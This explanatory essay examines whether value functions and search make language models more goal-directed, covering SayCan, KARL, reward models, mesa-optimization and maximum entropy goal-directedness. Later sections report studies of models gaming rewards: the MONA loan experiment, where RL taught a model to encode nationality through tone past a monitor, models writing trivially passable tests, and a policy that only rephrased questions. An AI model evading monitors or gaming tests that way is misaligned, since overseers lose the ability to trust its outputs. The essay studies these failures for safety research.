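# Does adding learned value functions and search to language models increase goal-directedness?

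## Language models, value functions, search and goal-directedness

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Developers train these models on very large bodies of writing. The simplest way to use one is to sample a continuation from these probabilities, one piece at a time. Researchers have also combined language models with value functions and search, which have a longer history in game-playing programs and robotics. A value function is a learned estimate of how well things will turn out from a given point. A search procedure generates several possible next steps and keeps those with the best estimates. Roughly, a system is goal-directed to the degree that its pursuit of some objective explains its choices. Whether adding a value function and search makes a language model more goal-directed depends on how one makes that definition precise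 and what one counts as part of the system.

If someone tells a kitchen robot that they have spilled a drink and asks for help, a language model on its own may suggest that they try a vacuum cleaner. This is a likely and sensible continuation of the text, but it is useless as a plan for the robot if the room has no vacuum cleaner or the robot cannot work one. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan et al., 2022) describes SayCan, a system designed to address this problem. The robot had a fixed set of short skills, each with a text label such as "find a sponge". The language model assigned each label a probability of being the right next line of the plan, instead of writing freely. A separate learned function estimated the chance that each skill would succeed from the robot's current situation. SayCan multiplied the two numbers, carried out the skill with the highest product, added its label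 to the plan, and repeated these steps until the highest-scoring label was "done".

Suppose the language model gives "pick up the sponge" a probability of 0.6 and "find a sponge" 0.3. No sponge is in view, so the success estimates are 0.05 and 0.9. Multiplying each probability by its success estimate gives 0.03 and 0.27, so the robot goes looking for a sponge. On 101 tasks in a real kitchen, adding the success estimates nearly doubled performance over versions without them. This did not require retraining the language model, only changing how the rest of the system used its probabilities.

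Current systems apply a similar method to text alone. *KARL* (2026) describes an agent that answers difficult questions by running queries over a collection of documents. At every turn, the language model writes two candidate steps (a query, a summary of its work so far, or a final answer). A second, much smaller language model estimates the chance that each candidate will lead to a correct final answer, and the program keeps the better one. On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to verify, the trained model scored 59.6 alone and 70.4 with this value-guided search. The higher score also depends on 17 parallel runs and a procedure for combining their answers, so the gain can't all be credited to the choice between steps. A related model trained on two tasks improved by about as much, from 58.5 to 69.5, with 20 parallel runs and no scoring of individual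 steps.

### Policies, rewards and values

The vocabulary for these systems comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical scores on the results of its actions. A *state* $s$ is the situation at a given moment, and an *action* $a$ is one of the options available there. A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ is a rule that gives a probability to each action in each state. A language model is a policy whose state is the text so far and whose action is the next token (a word or fragment of a word). The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the ones before. Actions can also be larger, such as a full sentence, a database query or a robot skill. The definition of a policy does not require a purpose, so a policy may come from imitation, coin flips or careful calculation.

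A *reward* is a number attached to a step or an outcome. The *return* is the sum of rewards from some moment onwards, often with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Value functions are expectations of the return:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^{k} r_{t+k} \,\Big|\, s_t = s\Big], \qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^{k} r_{t+k} \,\Big|\, s_t = s,\ a_t = a\Big].$$

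The state value, $V$, is the expected return from following the policy from a given state. The action value, $Q$, is the expected return from taking a particular action in that state and then following the policy. The superscript names the policy, which matters because the same chess position can be worth much more to a strong player than to a weak one. If the only reward is 1 for success at the end and 0 for failure, with no discounting, the value of a state is the probability of success. SayCan and KARL both rely on this special case. KARL therefore guides its search by the probability that the language model, continuing from a given partial attempt, will reach a correct answer.

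Two types of model related to the value function will come up often. An *outcome reward model* scores a finished answer, and a *process reward model* (PRM) scores each intermediate step. The three categories overlap in practice; for example, *KARL* uses its value model as an outcome reward model once a run is complete.

A value function becomes a policy once some procedure chooses the option with the highest value. In chess, *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) defines the value of a position as a win percentage taken from the chess engine Stockfish. A program that has action values can evaluate $Q(s,a)$ for every legal move and play the highest. If it has only state values, it evaluates the position each legal move would produce and picks the one that is worst for the opponent, who moves next.

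### Search

Search extends the comparison beyond the immediate options. For text, the possibilities form a tree whose root is the user's question. Each branch is a candidate next step, and each node is the question plus all the steps on the path so far. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) calls a step a "thought", which is a coherent piece of text, and defines a goal state as an end point whose final response the evaluator accepts. A search program repeatedly picks a node, has the language model propose continuations, scores them, and decides where to look next. Algorithms differ mainly in how they decide where to look next. Breadth-limited methods keep the best few nodes at each depth. A* orders the unfinished paths by cost so far plus estimated cost remaining. Monte Carlo tree search runs many simulated continuations and spends more of them on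 branches that have done well. SayCan and KARL search very shallowly by this standard. They compare options one step ahead, never go back, and rely on the value estimate instead of looking further.

*Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) describes this kind of design as externalizing the search, because the surrounding program explicitly chooses which partial solution to expand. In *external search*, a separate program generates, scores and selects among a model's candidate steps. In *internal search*, the model itself searches, in its written reasoning or in the numerical activations of its network.

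A related distinction is when a system optimizes. In *direct optimization*, it computes a good action for each situation by comparing alternatives against an objective. In *amortized optimization*, it learns a map from situations to good actions in advance, then applies the map without comparing alternatives. The terms come from *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post written at the AI company Conjecture. The post classes tree search as direct and learned policies and value functions as amortized. Most strong game programs combine the two, using networks to make quick guesses about promising moves and likely results, and search to improve on those guesses. The comparison by Ruoss and colleagues includes three forms of AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program. In their tournament, its policy network alone reached an Elo rating of 1777, its value network alone reached 1992, and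 the two together with 400 search simulations per move reached 2470. Under the usual Elo formula, the version with search has an expected score of about 94% against the value network alone.

### Two meanings of "goal-directed"

One way to define goal-directedness precisely is by its mechanism. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. Under this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs and cannot be determined from its inputs and outputs. For example, a bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle but runs no optimization algorithm. The optimizer is the person who searched through possible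 designs for one that would hold water.

The same distinction applies to neural networks. Training is a search over a network's parameters, so every trained network is the product of an optimizer, but it may or may not be an optimizer itself. Hubinger and colleagues call a trained network a *mesa-optimizer* (from the Greek for "below") if it runs a search of its own, guided by its own objective. That objective is the mesa-objective, and the one the training process used to select the network is the base objective. The two can differ without anyone noticing. For example, if every door in a set of training mazes is red and nothing else is, "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical rewards. Only a different maze, such as one with a blue door or a red chair, would show which goal the network has.

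The other meaning concerns behaviour, and its classic source is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971), which considers how an opponent might predict a chess computer's next move. In principle, the opponent could trace the electrical currents (the "physical stance") or follow the program line by line (the "design stance"), but the best chess programs were already too complicated for either in 1971. The opponent can still predict the move by assuming that the machine has certain information and goals, and asking which move would then be most rational. Dennett calls this the "intentional stance". People routinely take it towards animals. For example, everybody can tell which way a mouse will go if it can see a cat at one mousehole and cheese at another.

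Dennett holds that a system has beliefs and desires only if attributing them to it helps us predict what it will do. Where it does help, he takes that success to be an objective fact about the system and all there is to having beliefs and desires. *True Believers* (1981) gives the example of a lectern that "wants" to stay where it is. The description fits, but it adds no predictive power, because we already knew that the lectern would stay put and made up the desire to match. Dennett also warns against confusing the claim that talk of beliefs and goals picks out a real pattern in behaviour with the claim that a matching pattern exists inside the head, with an internal state for each belief. He thought some loose version of the second claim would probably turn out true of people, but one can doubt it and still accept the first.

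On the behavioural reading, goal-directedness comes in degrees. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of Dennett's view for AI safety readers, recommends asking how much sense it makes to treat a system as an agent instead of arguing about whether it "is an agent".

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a numerical measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG is how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a given utility function $U$ (a function that scores outcomes) than by guessing at random.

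To do this one needs to know what pursuing $U$ would look like, and it would be unfair to count only perfect pursuit. So for every level of expected utility that any policy could attain, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy that reaches exactly this level and is otherwise as random as possible. "As random as possible" means having the highest entropy, a standard measure of unpredictability; the point is to build in no assumptions beyond the level of success. The resulting set $\Pi_U^{\text{maxent}}$ runs from the worst possible performance on $U$, through chance, to the best. MEG takes the member of the set that best predicts the actual policy $\pi$ and subtracts the accuracy of a uniform guess:

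$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U^{\text{maxent}}} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right].$$

Here $D$ ranges over the system's decisions, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is the information each decision depends on, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options. Accuracy is the average logarithm of the predicted probability of what the system did. It is measured in nats if the logarithms are natural.

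Their running example is a mouse in the middle of a short corridor. A block of cheese lies to the left or to the right with equal probability, and the mouse can see which. It moves one way or the other. The utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. Suppose that the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time. For a single decision the maximum entropy policies have a simple form, in which the probability of a move is proportional to $\exp(\beta \times \text{expected utility})$. The parameter $\beta$ measures how strongly the choice favours utility: 0 gives a coin flip and infinity gives perfect choice. The best predictor of this mouse is the one that also goes to the cheese 80% of the time, so

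$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+e^{-\beta}} = 0.8 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \beta = \log 2 .$$

Its average log-probability is $0.8\log 0.8 + 0.2\log 0.2 = -0.50$. A uniform guess gets $\log \tfrac12 = -0.69$, so the difference is 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable with infinite $\beta$ and scores $0 - (-0.69) = 0.69$ nats, the maximum for one choice between two options.

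The measure is unsigned, so a mouse that runs away from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, with $\beta = -\log 2$, and a mouse that always avoids it scores the full 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that reliable failure is no more accidental than reliable success, though they note that one could attach a minus sign whenever performance falls below chance. A high MEG can therefore mean that a system works against $U$ rather than wanting it, and the sign of $\beta$ distinguishes the two.

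Doubling every utility, or adding a constant, leaves MEG unchanged, because $\beta$ adjusts to compensate. A system scores zero for any utility function that its decisions cannot influence. The maximum score is the sum of $\log|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ over all decisions, so it rises with the number of decisions and options, and raw scores from a one-step task and a hundred-step task are not comparable. Dennett's lectern has only one option, so its maximum score is $\log 1 = 0$ and it does not count as goal-directed.

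If nobody knows which utility function to test, one can take the highest MEG over a class of utility functions, but the class must exclude those defined over the system's own actions. Any deterministic policy scores the maximum for the utility function "do exactly what this policy does", which is why MacDermott and colleagues think it uninformative to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs. One has to measure it towards something the text brings about, such as a solved problem or a clean floor. Even then, the goal may not be unique. They prove that when all of a system's influence on an outcome passes through an intermediate condition, the system's MEG towards that condition is at least as high as its MEG towards the outcome.

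The mouse example can be extended to a language model with a scorer, though the paper doesn't do this. Suppose the mouse that gets the cheese 80% of the time only proposes moves, and a program draws two independent proposals and carries out the one that a perfect cheese detector rates higher. The system now misses the cheese only when both proposals are wrong, which happens 4% of the time, and MEG rises from 0.19 to 0.53 nats, although the mouse hasn't changed. If the detector's ratings are reversed, the system with two proposals gets the cheese 64% of the time and MEG falls to 0.04. With ten proposals it gets the cheese only 11% of the time, and MEG is 0.35 because the system now usually avoids the cheese. So in the behavioural sense, selection by a scorer can raise goal-directedness substantially, and the scorer determines which goal the system is directed towards.

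### A thermostat, a table and a search program

A simple machine can be goal-directed in one of the two senses but not the other. Dennett applies the intentional stance to a thermostat, which turns off the boiler once it "believes" that the room has reached the desired temperature. If switching the boiler on below 20 degrees and off above it is the best available choice at each reading, a utility function that rewards a room near 20 degrees predicts every switch, and MEG is close to its maximum. The thermostat works by comparing the temperature reading with the setting on its dial. That setting is a target of sorts, but the thermostat generates no alternatives and predicts no consequences, so it does not meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer.

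Suppose a chess program searches thousands of continuations before each move, and a giant table lists the move it would make in every position. The table would play identical chess and have the same MEG for winning, since MEG depends only on the policy and the environment. Anyone would call the program an optimizer, but Hubinger and colleagues state that a model which stores the correct output for each input separately can never be a mesa-optimizer. The optimization behind the table's moves happened earlier, when someone ran the search program to fill in the table.

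Chess has far too many positions for such a table to exist, but real networks come closer to it than one would expect. Ruoss and colleagues trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's action values from the position alone, and had it play the move with the highest prediction, without look-ahead. It reached a blitz rating of 2895 against human players on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of a set of 10,000 chess puzzles, compared with 95.6% for AlphaZero with 400 simulations. Almost every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data, so the network is not a lookup table and must have learned something general. Its good play doesn't show whether that includes internal search, which is a question for interpretability, the study of what networks compute inside.

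This network is also a borderline case under the mechanistic definition. The program around it scores about thirty legal moves against a learned objective and picks the best. That is a search, but a very short one, and SayCan's comparison of skills is just as short. Ruoss and colleagues also trained a version that predicts Stockfish's preferred move directly, without this comparison.

The mechanism matters even when behaviour has been the same, because it affects what a system does in new situations. Suppose the rules change so that the player who gets checkmated wins. Someone can alter the search program's test for a win, and it will play for the new result from the next move. The table will keep listing moves that suit the old rules until somebody recomputes all of it. Hubinger and colleagues argue more generally that a system which computes its behaviour from an objective should keep pursuing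 that objective more robustly when circumstances change. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* adds that a direct optimizer with enough computing power can depart arbitrarily far from its past behaviour, whereas an amortized one can only generalize as far as its learned map allows. This difference matters in practice to anyone worried about AI systems pursuing the wrong goals. However, Hubinger and colleagues say that they *assume* search gives rise to coherent objectives, and that it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for them.

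Dennett partly connects the two meanings. A thermostat's few responses could come from almost any mechanism. As a system's behaviour grows more varied, the number of situations it must handle grows too fast for a finite brain or computer to store a separate response to each, so something compact and general must produce the behaviour. Rich behavioural evidence therefore limits what the mechanism could be, but it falls well short of showing that the mechanism is a search with an objective.

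### Capability, and the boundary of the system

Goal-directedness is easy to confuse with capability because both tend to lead to success. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a language model navigated grid mazes towards a marked square. Its moves departed further from the best route as the mazes grew larger and the walls denser. The instruction stayed the same, so the obvious explanation is that the harder mazes exceeded the model's skill. A system may consistently fail at a goal it is pursuing, which is one reason critics object to relying on behavioural measures alone.

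Success at a task can also be a misleading measure of goal-directedness. In a second experiment, MacDermott and colleagues took policies that were optimal for reaching a goal region in a small grid world and enlarged the region from one square to four. MEG for reaching the region fell, although the policies were still optimal, because achieving a goal is weak evidence of pursuing it when many policies would achieve it. When they let the utility function vary, however, MEG stayed high, because the policies always headed for the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal described them better than the official one did. By the same reasoning, KARL's improvement from 59.6 to 70.4 is primarily a gain in capability. Showing a gain in goal-directedness would require evidence that correct answers, or some other objective, predict the system's choices better than before.

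*"Aligned" foundation models don't imply aligned systems*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that people usually judge a model by the most obvious way of running it, which is to give it an input and read the output. The post calls this the "trivial system". The same model can also run in a loop with tools, memory and a scorer, and what the resulting system can do depends on the loop as well as the model. In the software behind *KARL*, for example, one component generates each next step. The standard version of this component calls the language model once. The value-guided version calls the model for two candidates, scores both and returns the better one. Swapping one version for the other requires no changes to the rest of the software.

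Adding the scorer does not change the language model itself, which remains the same policy with any internal search it already had. But the combined system closely fits Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer, since it searches among candidate steps for the one that scores highest on an objective represented within the system. It is not a mesa-optimizer, because programmers wrote the search loop and it did not emerge from training. Hubinger and colleagues discuss designs of this type, in which the search is hard-coded and the learned part supplies only the objective, and suggest that they may reduce the benefit of an optimizer forming inside the network.

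KARL's loop optimizes something narrower than "answering the question". It selects the step with the highest predicted probability that the language model will finish with an answer marked correct, and that prediction can be wrong. The score covers only that question and nothing after the answer. In SayCan, the objective is split between the parts. The value functions estimate only whether a skill will succeed, not whether it would help with the spill, so selecting by them alone would pick whichever skill was easiest. Relevance to the request comes entirely from the language model's probabilities, which may be highest for picking up a sponge that is not there. The scorer also affects only the choice among the candidates it receives. If both steps written by KARL's language model are bad, the loop still carries out the one with the higher score.

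## How a value model is trained and what it scores

A loop like KARL's, which picks the better of two candidate steps, can only select for what its value model measures, and that depends mostly on the labels used to train the model. Two value models can give the same half-finished answer a score of 0.75, although one is estimating the chance that the latest step is correct and the other the chance that the whole attempt will succeed. A search program handles both scores in the same way, but using the first selects for steps that are likely to be correct, while using the second selects for steps that are likely to lead to a successful attempt.

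### Scoring finished answers

An outcome reward model takes a question and a complete answer as input. In mathematics the label $y$ is cheap to get: a program compares the final answer with the known one and records 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The model outputs a score $r$ between 0 and 1, and training minimizes the cross-entropy loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\big[\,y \log r + (1-y)\log(1-r)\,\big].$$

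This loss is largest for confident mistakes. If the model cannot tell a group of answers apart and 70% of them are correct, its loss is lowest when it scores them all 0.7, so one can read the output as a probability. The weakness is that the labels don't depend on the reasoning, so a solution in which two mistakes cancel out gets the same label as a sound one.

An outcome reward model can also become a value function without being intended as one. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained theirs to predict after every token whether the final answer would be correct, though they used only the last prediction. Partway through a solution, the best possible prediction is the share of solutions with the same beginning that reach a correct answer. This is the $V^{\pi}$ defined earlier, where $\pi$ is the policy that wrote the training solutions.

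### Human labels for steps

The main product of that project was a process reward model. Human labelers read solutions to problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, and marked each step positive, negative or neutral. The model takes the question and the steps so far, and outputs the probability that the latest step is correct. It is again trained with cross-entropy loss, with the labeler's mark on that step treated as one more token to predict. Labelers mostly stopped at the first mistake, because it is unclear what "correct" means for a step that builds on an error. The training set had about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Most labels came from solutions that the current reward model scored highly despite a wrong final answer, since these were sure to contain a mistake that the model had not detected.

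Lightman and colleagues scored each whole solution by multiplying its step probabilities together. They then had a language model write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems and kept the top-ranked solution to each problem. The process reward model's choice was correct 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the outcome reward model's choice and 69.6% for the most common answer. The two reward models were trained on different sets of solutions, so the gap between them may not be due only to the type of label. In a second experiment, the researchers trained small models on identical solutions, using the large process reward model in place of human labelers. The models trained on step labels again did better, at every training set size.

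### Sampling continuations

Human labels are expensive. *Math-Shepherd*, by Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), replaced the labelers with a second language model, the "completer", which finishes a partial solution several times. A program then checks the final answers. Suppose the completer writes 8 continuations of a half-finished solution and 6 of them reach the right answer. The target is $6/8 = 0.75$, and the loss

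$$-\big[\,0.75\log r + 0.25 \log (1-r)\,\big]$$

is lowest when the model outputs exactly 0.75. Wang and colleagues did use 8 continuations, but they trained on a cruder label, which is 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 if none does. It was easier to fit into ordinary language-model training, and the resulting models performed about as well.

With 6 successes in 8 samples, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9. The cruder label is 1 if at least one continuation succeeds. If only one continuation in ten succeeds, the chance that at least one of 8 does is $1 - 0.9^8 = 0.57$, so a position that rarely leads to success will often get the label 1. This may be why more sampling did not improve the cruder label. On 160 steps that people had also labeled, it agreed with them 86% of the time with 4 continuations, and agreement fell as the number of continuations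 grew.

The 0.75 also depends on which policy completes the half-finished solution. A weaker policy might have a success rate of 0.2 from the same position. If the original policy could make four attempts and always recognize a right answer among them, its success rate would be $1 - 0.25^4 = 0.996$. A value model trained on one policy's results can therefore misjudge another policy's chances. Adding search also changes the chances of success, because a system that picks good steps will usually do better than the policy thatganerated the training labels without search.

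*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes two kinds of wrong label that this method produces. A mistaken step gets a high score when the policy later corrects itself, and a sound step gets a low score when the policy later blunders. These labels are wrong as judgments of whether the step is correct, but they may be accurate estimates of how often this particular policy will succeed. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines a step's quality in this second way, as the probability of a correct final answer given everything written so far, and treats the sampled continuations as evidence about that probability.

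### Value networks and temporal-difference learning

Some value models are by-products of reinforcement learning. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning method for language models, trains a value network alongside the policy. The network takes a partial text and predicts the return from that point on. Its loss is usually the squared difference between the prediction and the return. PPO uses these predictions to measure whether a text turned out better or worse than expected.

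*Don't throw away your value model!* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) describes a version in which the finished text earns a reward and every token carries a penalty for departing from what the original language model would have written. The value network therefore predicts the final reward minus the penalties still to come, so its output is not a probability. Developers usually discard the value network after training and release only the policy, but Liu and colleagues kept it and used it to guide search. On the task of continuing a gloomy passage in a positive tone, this raised the share of successful continuations by 34 percentage points over the policy alone.

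Waiting for the end of each text makes for noisy targets, since a good opening can be followed by bad luck. *Temporal-difference learning* instead corrects each estimate using the next one:

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \eta\,\big[\,r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\,\big],$$

where $\eta$ sets how far each correction goes. Take the half-finished solution with its estimate of 0.75, and say that the policy writes one more step and the model scores the longer text at 0.90. With no reward yet, no discounting and $\eta = 0.1$, the old estimate moves up to 0.765. Actual rewards enter only where the model receives them, typically at the end, and repeated corrections carry them back to earlier positions. The drawback is that the model learns partly from its own guesses, including the bad ones.

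A related method, value iteration, uses the highest estimate among the possible next positions instead of the estimate for the position the policy reached. If the policy is equally likely to take either of two steps, leading to positions worth 0.9 and 0.4, temporal-difference learning settles on 0.65 and value iteration on 0.9. The higher value is right for a system that will reliably pick the better step, so the score already assumes good choices later on.

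### Self-taught lookahead

Mendes and Ritter (2025), in *Language Models can Self-Improve at State-Value Estimation for Better Search*, adapted value iteration to a setting with no rewards at all. Their main test was WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent has to buy an item that matches a written description. A policy model proposes several actions on the current page. The value model looks at the page that each one leads to, writes a short assessment, and gives a number. The target for the current page $s$ is

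$$y(s) = \gamma \max_{a} V_k\big(T(s,a)\big),$$

where $T(s,a)$ is the page reached by action $a$ and $V_k$ is the current value model. Each training example also includes the best action in words, the page it led to and the assessment of that page. The loss is the ordinary one for predicting text. Given a new page, the trained model first writes out an imagined action and its result, and only then a score.

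Fifty shopping tasks yielded about 1,500 training examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo proposed actions, a small open model (Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters) scored them, and the program took the highest-scoring one. On 500 test tasks, training the scorer raised the success rate from 26.4% to 36.6%. In a separate comparison, training on only the numbers in the examples raised the success rate from 30% to 34%, while training on the full text raised it to 42%. More rounds of training brought no further improvement on WebShop, which Mendes and Ritter attribute to the difficulty of simulating more than one step ahead in such a complex environment.

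On this shopping task, at least, success depended more on the model scoring the steps than on the policy proposing them. With the untrained scorer, when the stronger GPT-4o replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo as the policy, success stayed almost the same, at 25.8%. Keeping GPT-3.5 Turbo as the policy and using GPT-4o as the scorer raised success to 40.6%.

Because there is no external reward, the standard for a good page has to come from the language model's existing judgment. Lookahead improves on that judgment by showing where the links lead, but it doesn't check the result against a successful purchase. So if the original model overrates a certain type of page, the pages leading to it will also get inflated scores.

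### Correct steps and promising steps

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that researchers use "process reward model" both for models that judge whether a step is correct and for models that predict eventual success. The two kinds of model often agree, but not always. Suppose the task is to solve $x^2 - 5x + 6 = 0$, and the policy succeeds 60% of the time when it starts with no steps written. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

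| Next step | Correct? | Chance of success afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This is a quadratic equation." | Yes | 0.60 | 0 |
| "It factors as $(x-2)(x-3) = 0$." | Yes | 0.98 | +0.38 |
| "It factors as $(x-1)(x-6) = 0$." | No | 0.45 | −0.15 |
| "Try $x = 0.01$, which gives 5.9501." | Yes | 0.30 | −0.30 |

A model that scored correctness perfectly would rate three of these steps equally and reject only the wrong factorization. One that perfectly predicted success would score the wrong factorization above trying 0.01, because this policy often multiplies out the brackets and finds its mistake, but usually runs out of space once it starts testing increasing values in steps of 0.01.

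Correctness also cannot recover after an error, although the chance of success can. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) counts a step as an error if its conclusion is false or does not follow from the earlier steps, and treats the solution as incorrect from that step onward.

Whether a model scores a step's correctness or predicts eventual success matters more for goal-directedness than how the model is trained. Judging whether a step is correct requires only that step and the ones before it. A system that picks steps this way will produce valid reasoning, but the score doesn't reward progress towards an answer. Lightman and colleagues saw this problem early in their data collection, when they continued solutions from a randomly chosen step that labelers had accepted, preferring steps marked as making progress. The solutions often got stuck in long runs of reasonable remarks that barely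 moved towards an answer. A system guided by predictions of success can instead choose an awkward step over a tidy one because it is more likely to lead to success ten steps later, which is much of what people mean by pursuing a goal.

Both systems compare options against a score, so both fit Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer. They differ in their objective, which is a standard each step should meet in one system and a result the steps should bring about in the other. This difference also affects the behavioral measure, MEG, because MEG is uninformative for goals defined over a system's own actions, and "write valid steps" is close to such a goal.

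In practice, human labels fall somewhere between the two. Lightman's labelers marked a step positive only if it was correct and made progress. An earlier definition from Uesato and colleagues, which *AutoPRM* (2024) adopts, also counts a step as an error if it makes the right answer unreachable without revising that step, so labelers have to think ahead to judge it. *VersaPRM* (2025), which covers subjects beyond mathematics, is more lenient and accepts a step in the wrong direction if the approach is logical. Whether every step is correct is a good guide to a correct answer when a program ranks only complete solutions, but the lack of foresight becomes a problem when the program has to choose one step at a time.

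### Progress

The last column of the table is a third kind of score. Reinforcement learning calls it the *advantage*, which is the value of taking a step minus the value of the position before it:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s).$$

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue that process rewards should measure how much each step changes the chance of success. Suppose one partial solution has a 60% chance of success and its next step lowers that to 55%, while another has a 30% chance and its next step raises it to 50%. Ranking by chance of success favors the first, even though its latest step made success less likely. A search that ranks this way and keeps only a few candidates can end up keeping attempts that started well but are getting worse. Setlur and colleagues therefore keep the success estimate and add a progress term to it.

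Progress is the difference between two success estimates, so it is just as forward-looking as they are. Adding up the progress of every step in a finished solution cancels the intermediate estimates and leaves the final result minus the starting estimate. Scoring progress therefore changes how much credit each step gets, but a high total still means a correct answer. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) uses the same subtraction to look for mistakes, classifying a step by how much the reward model's score changes between the start and end of that step.

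It also matters whose chance of success the score tracks. Setlur and colleagues measure a step's progress by how much it changes the chance of success of a separate policy, which they call the prover. A very strong prover can recover from almost any step and a very weak one fails after every step, so a step barely changes either one's chance of success. Provers of intermediate strength worked best, and for the largest model they tested, a smaller model was a better prover than the model itself. When they rewarded a policy directly with a strong prover's chance of success, the policy learned only to rephrase the question. The rephrasings scored highly, presumably because the prover could solve the problem just as well from there.

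With a suitable prover, searching step by step was over 8% more accurate than using an outcome reward model to choose among complete solutions. A policy trained with the combined score as its reward needed about one sixth as many samples to match the accuracy of one trained on outcome rewards.

### The safety case for supervising steps

If developers reward only results, a model can earn the reward by any method that produces them, including methods nobody would approve of. Lightman and colleagues argue that supervising steps is safer because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse, and that it should also make the reasoning easier to follow. Supervising steps also performed better in their experiments, so developers would not have to give up accuracy for safety. They don't know how far these results hold outside mathematics.

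The safety argument, however, depends on where the step labels come from. Human labelers judge whether the reasoning in a step is sound. *Math-Shepherd* instead scores a step by whether a model's completions from that point tend to reach the right answer. This gives feedback on every step, but the feedback is based only on outcomes, so a bad step that reliably leads to a good result gets a good score. People call both methods "process supervision", but the safety argument supports only the one that uses human judgment.

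This matters more because judging each step on its merits is often impractical for agents that act in the world. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the correctness of a single action is not clear-cut in such cases, and that developers have to estimate it from the eventual outcome.

### One step at a time, with far-sighted approval

A team at Google DeepMind tested whether a system can act with foresight without learning from outcomes. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, start from the fact that ordinary reinforcement learning favors actions that maximize

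$$r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big],$$

the immediate reward plus the value of the next state $s'$, as learned from what happened afterwards. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, maximizes

$$r^{I}(s,a) + r^{A}(s,a)$$

instead. Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgment, made without seeing the consequences, of how useful the action will be later on. The two formulas have the same shape, and in both of them the second term looks ahead. The difference is that in MONA the foresight comes from the overseer, so training has no reason to favor a plan whose benefits the overseer can't see.

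In one experiment, a language model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected them based on the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision, and a monitor penalized any mention of it. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to convey nationality through tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favorably and an otherwise identical English applicant's with suspicion, which the monitor did not detect. The model trained with MONA had the same rewards, but each step was trained only on its own reward, and changing the nationality on an application did not affect its decisions. In a second experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then the program. Ordinary training led to tests that were correct but trivially easy to pass. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own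 tests but higher on a separate set of good tests.

Farquhar and colleagues then changed the source of the approval. Instead of using a judgment on the rewritten application, they had a frozen copy of a model make the loan decision from it and used the result. The hidden signals came back because the rewriting model learned to influence the frozen one. This is *Math-Shepherd*'s procedure with a single continuation, and Farquhar and colleagues explicitly rule out such step labels. The trouble came from learning the value estimate from results, which can reward a plan for reasons that no overseer has considered. The experiment suggests that looking ahead alone doesn't make a value estimate dangerous.

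MONA can't prevent misbehavior that fits within one step, such as flattering the user, and the model still has an incentive to make each step look good to the overseer. It also rules out brilliant plans that the overseer doesn't recognize as good. For these reasons, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025.

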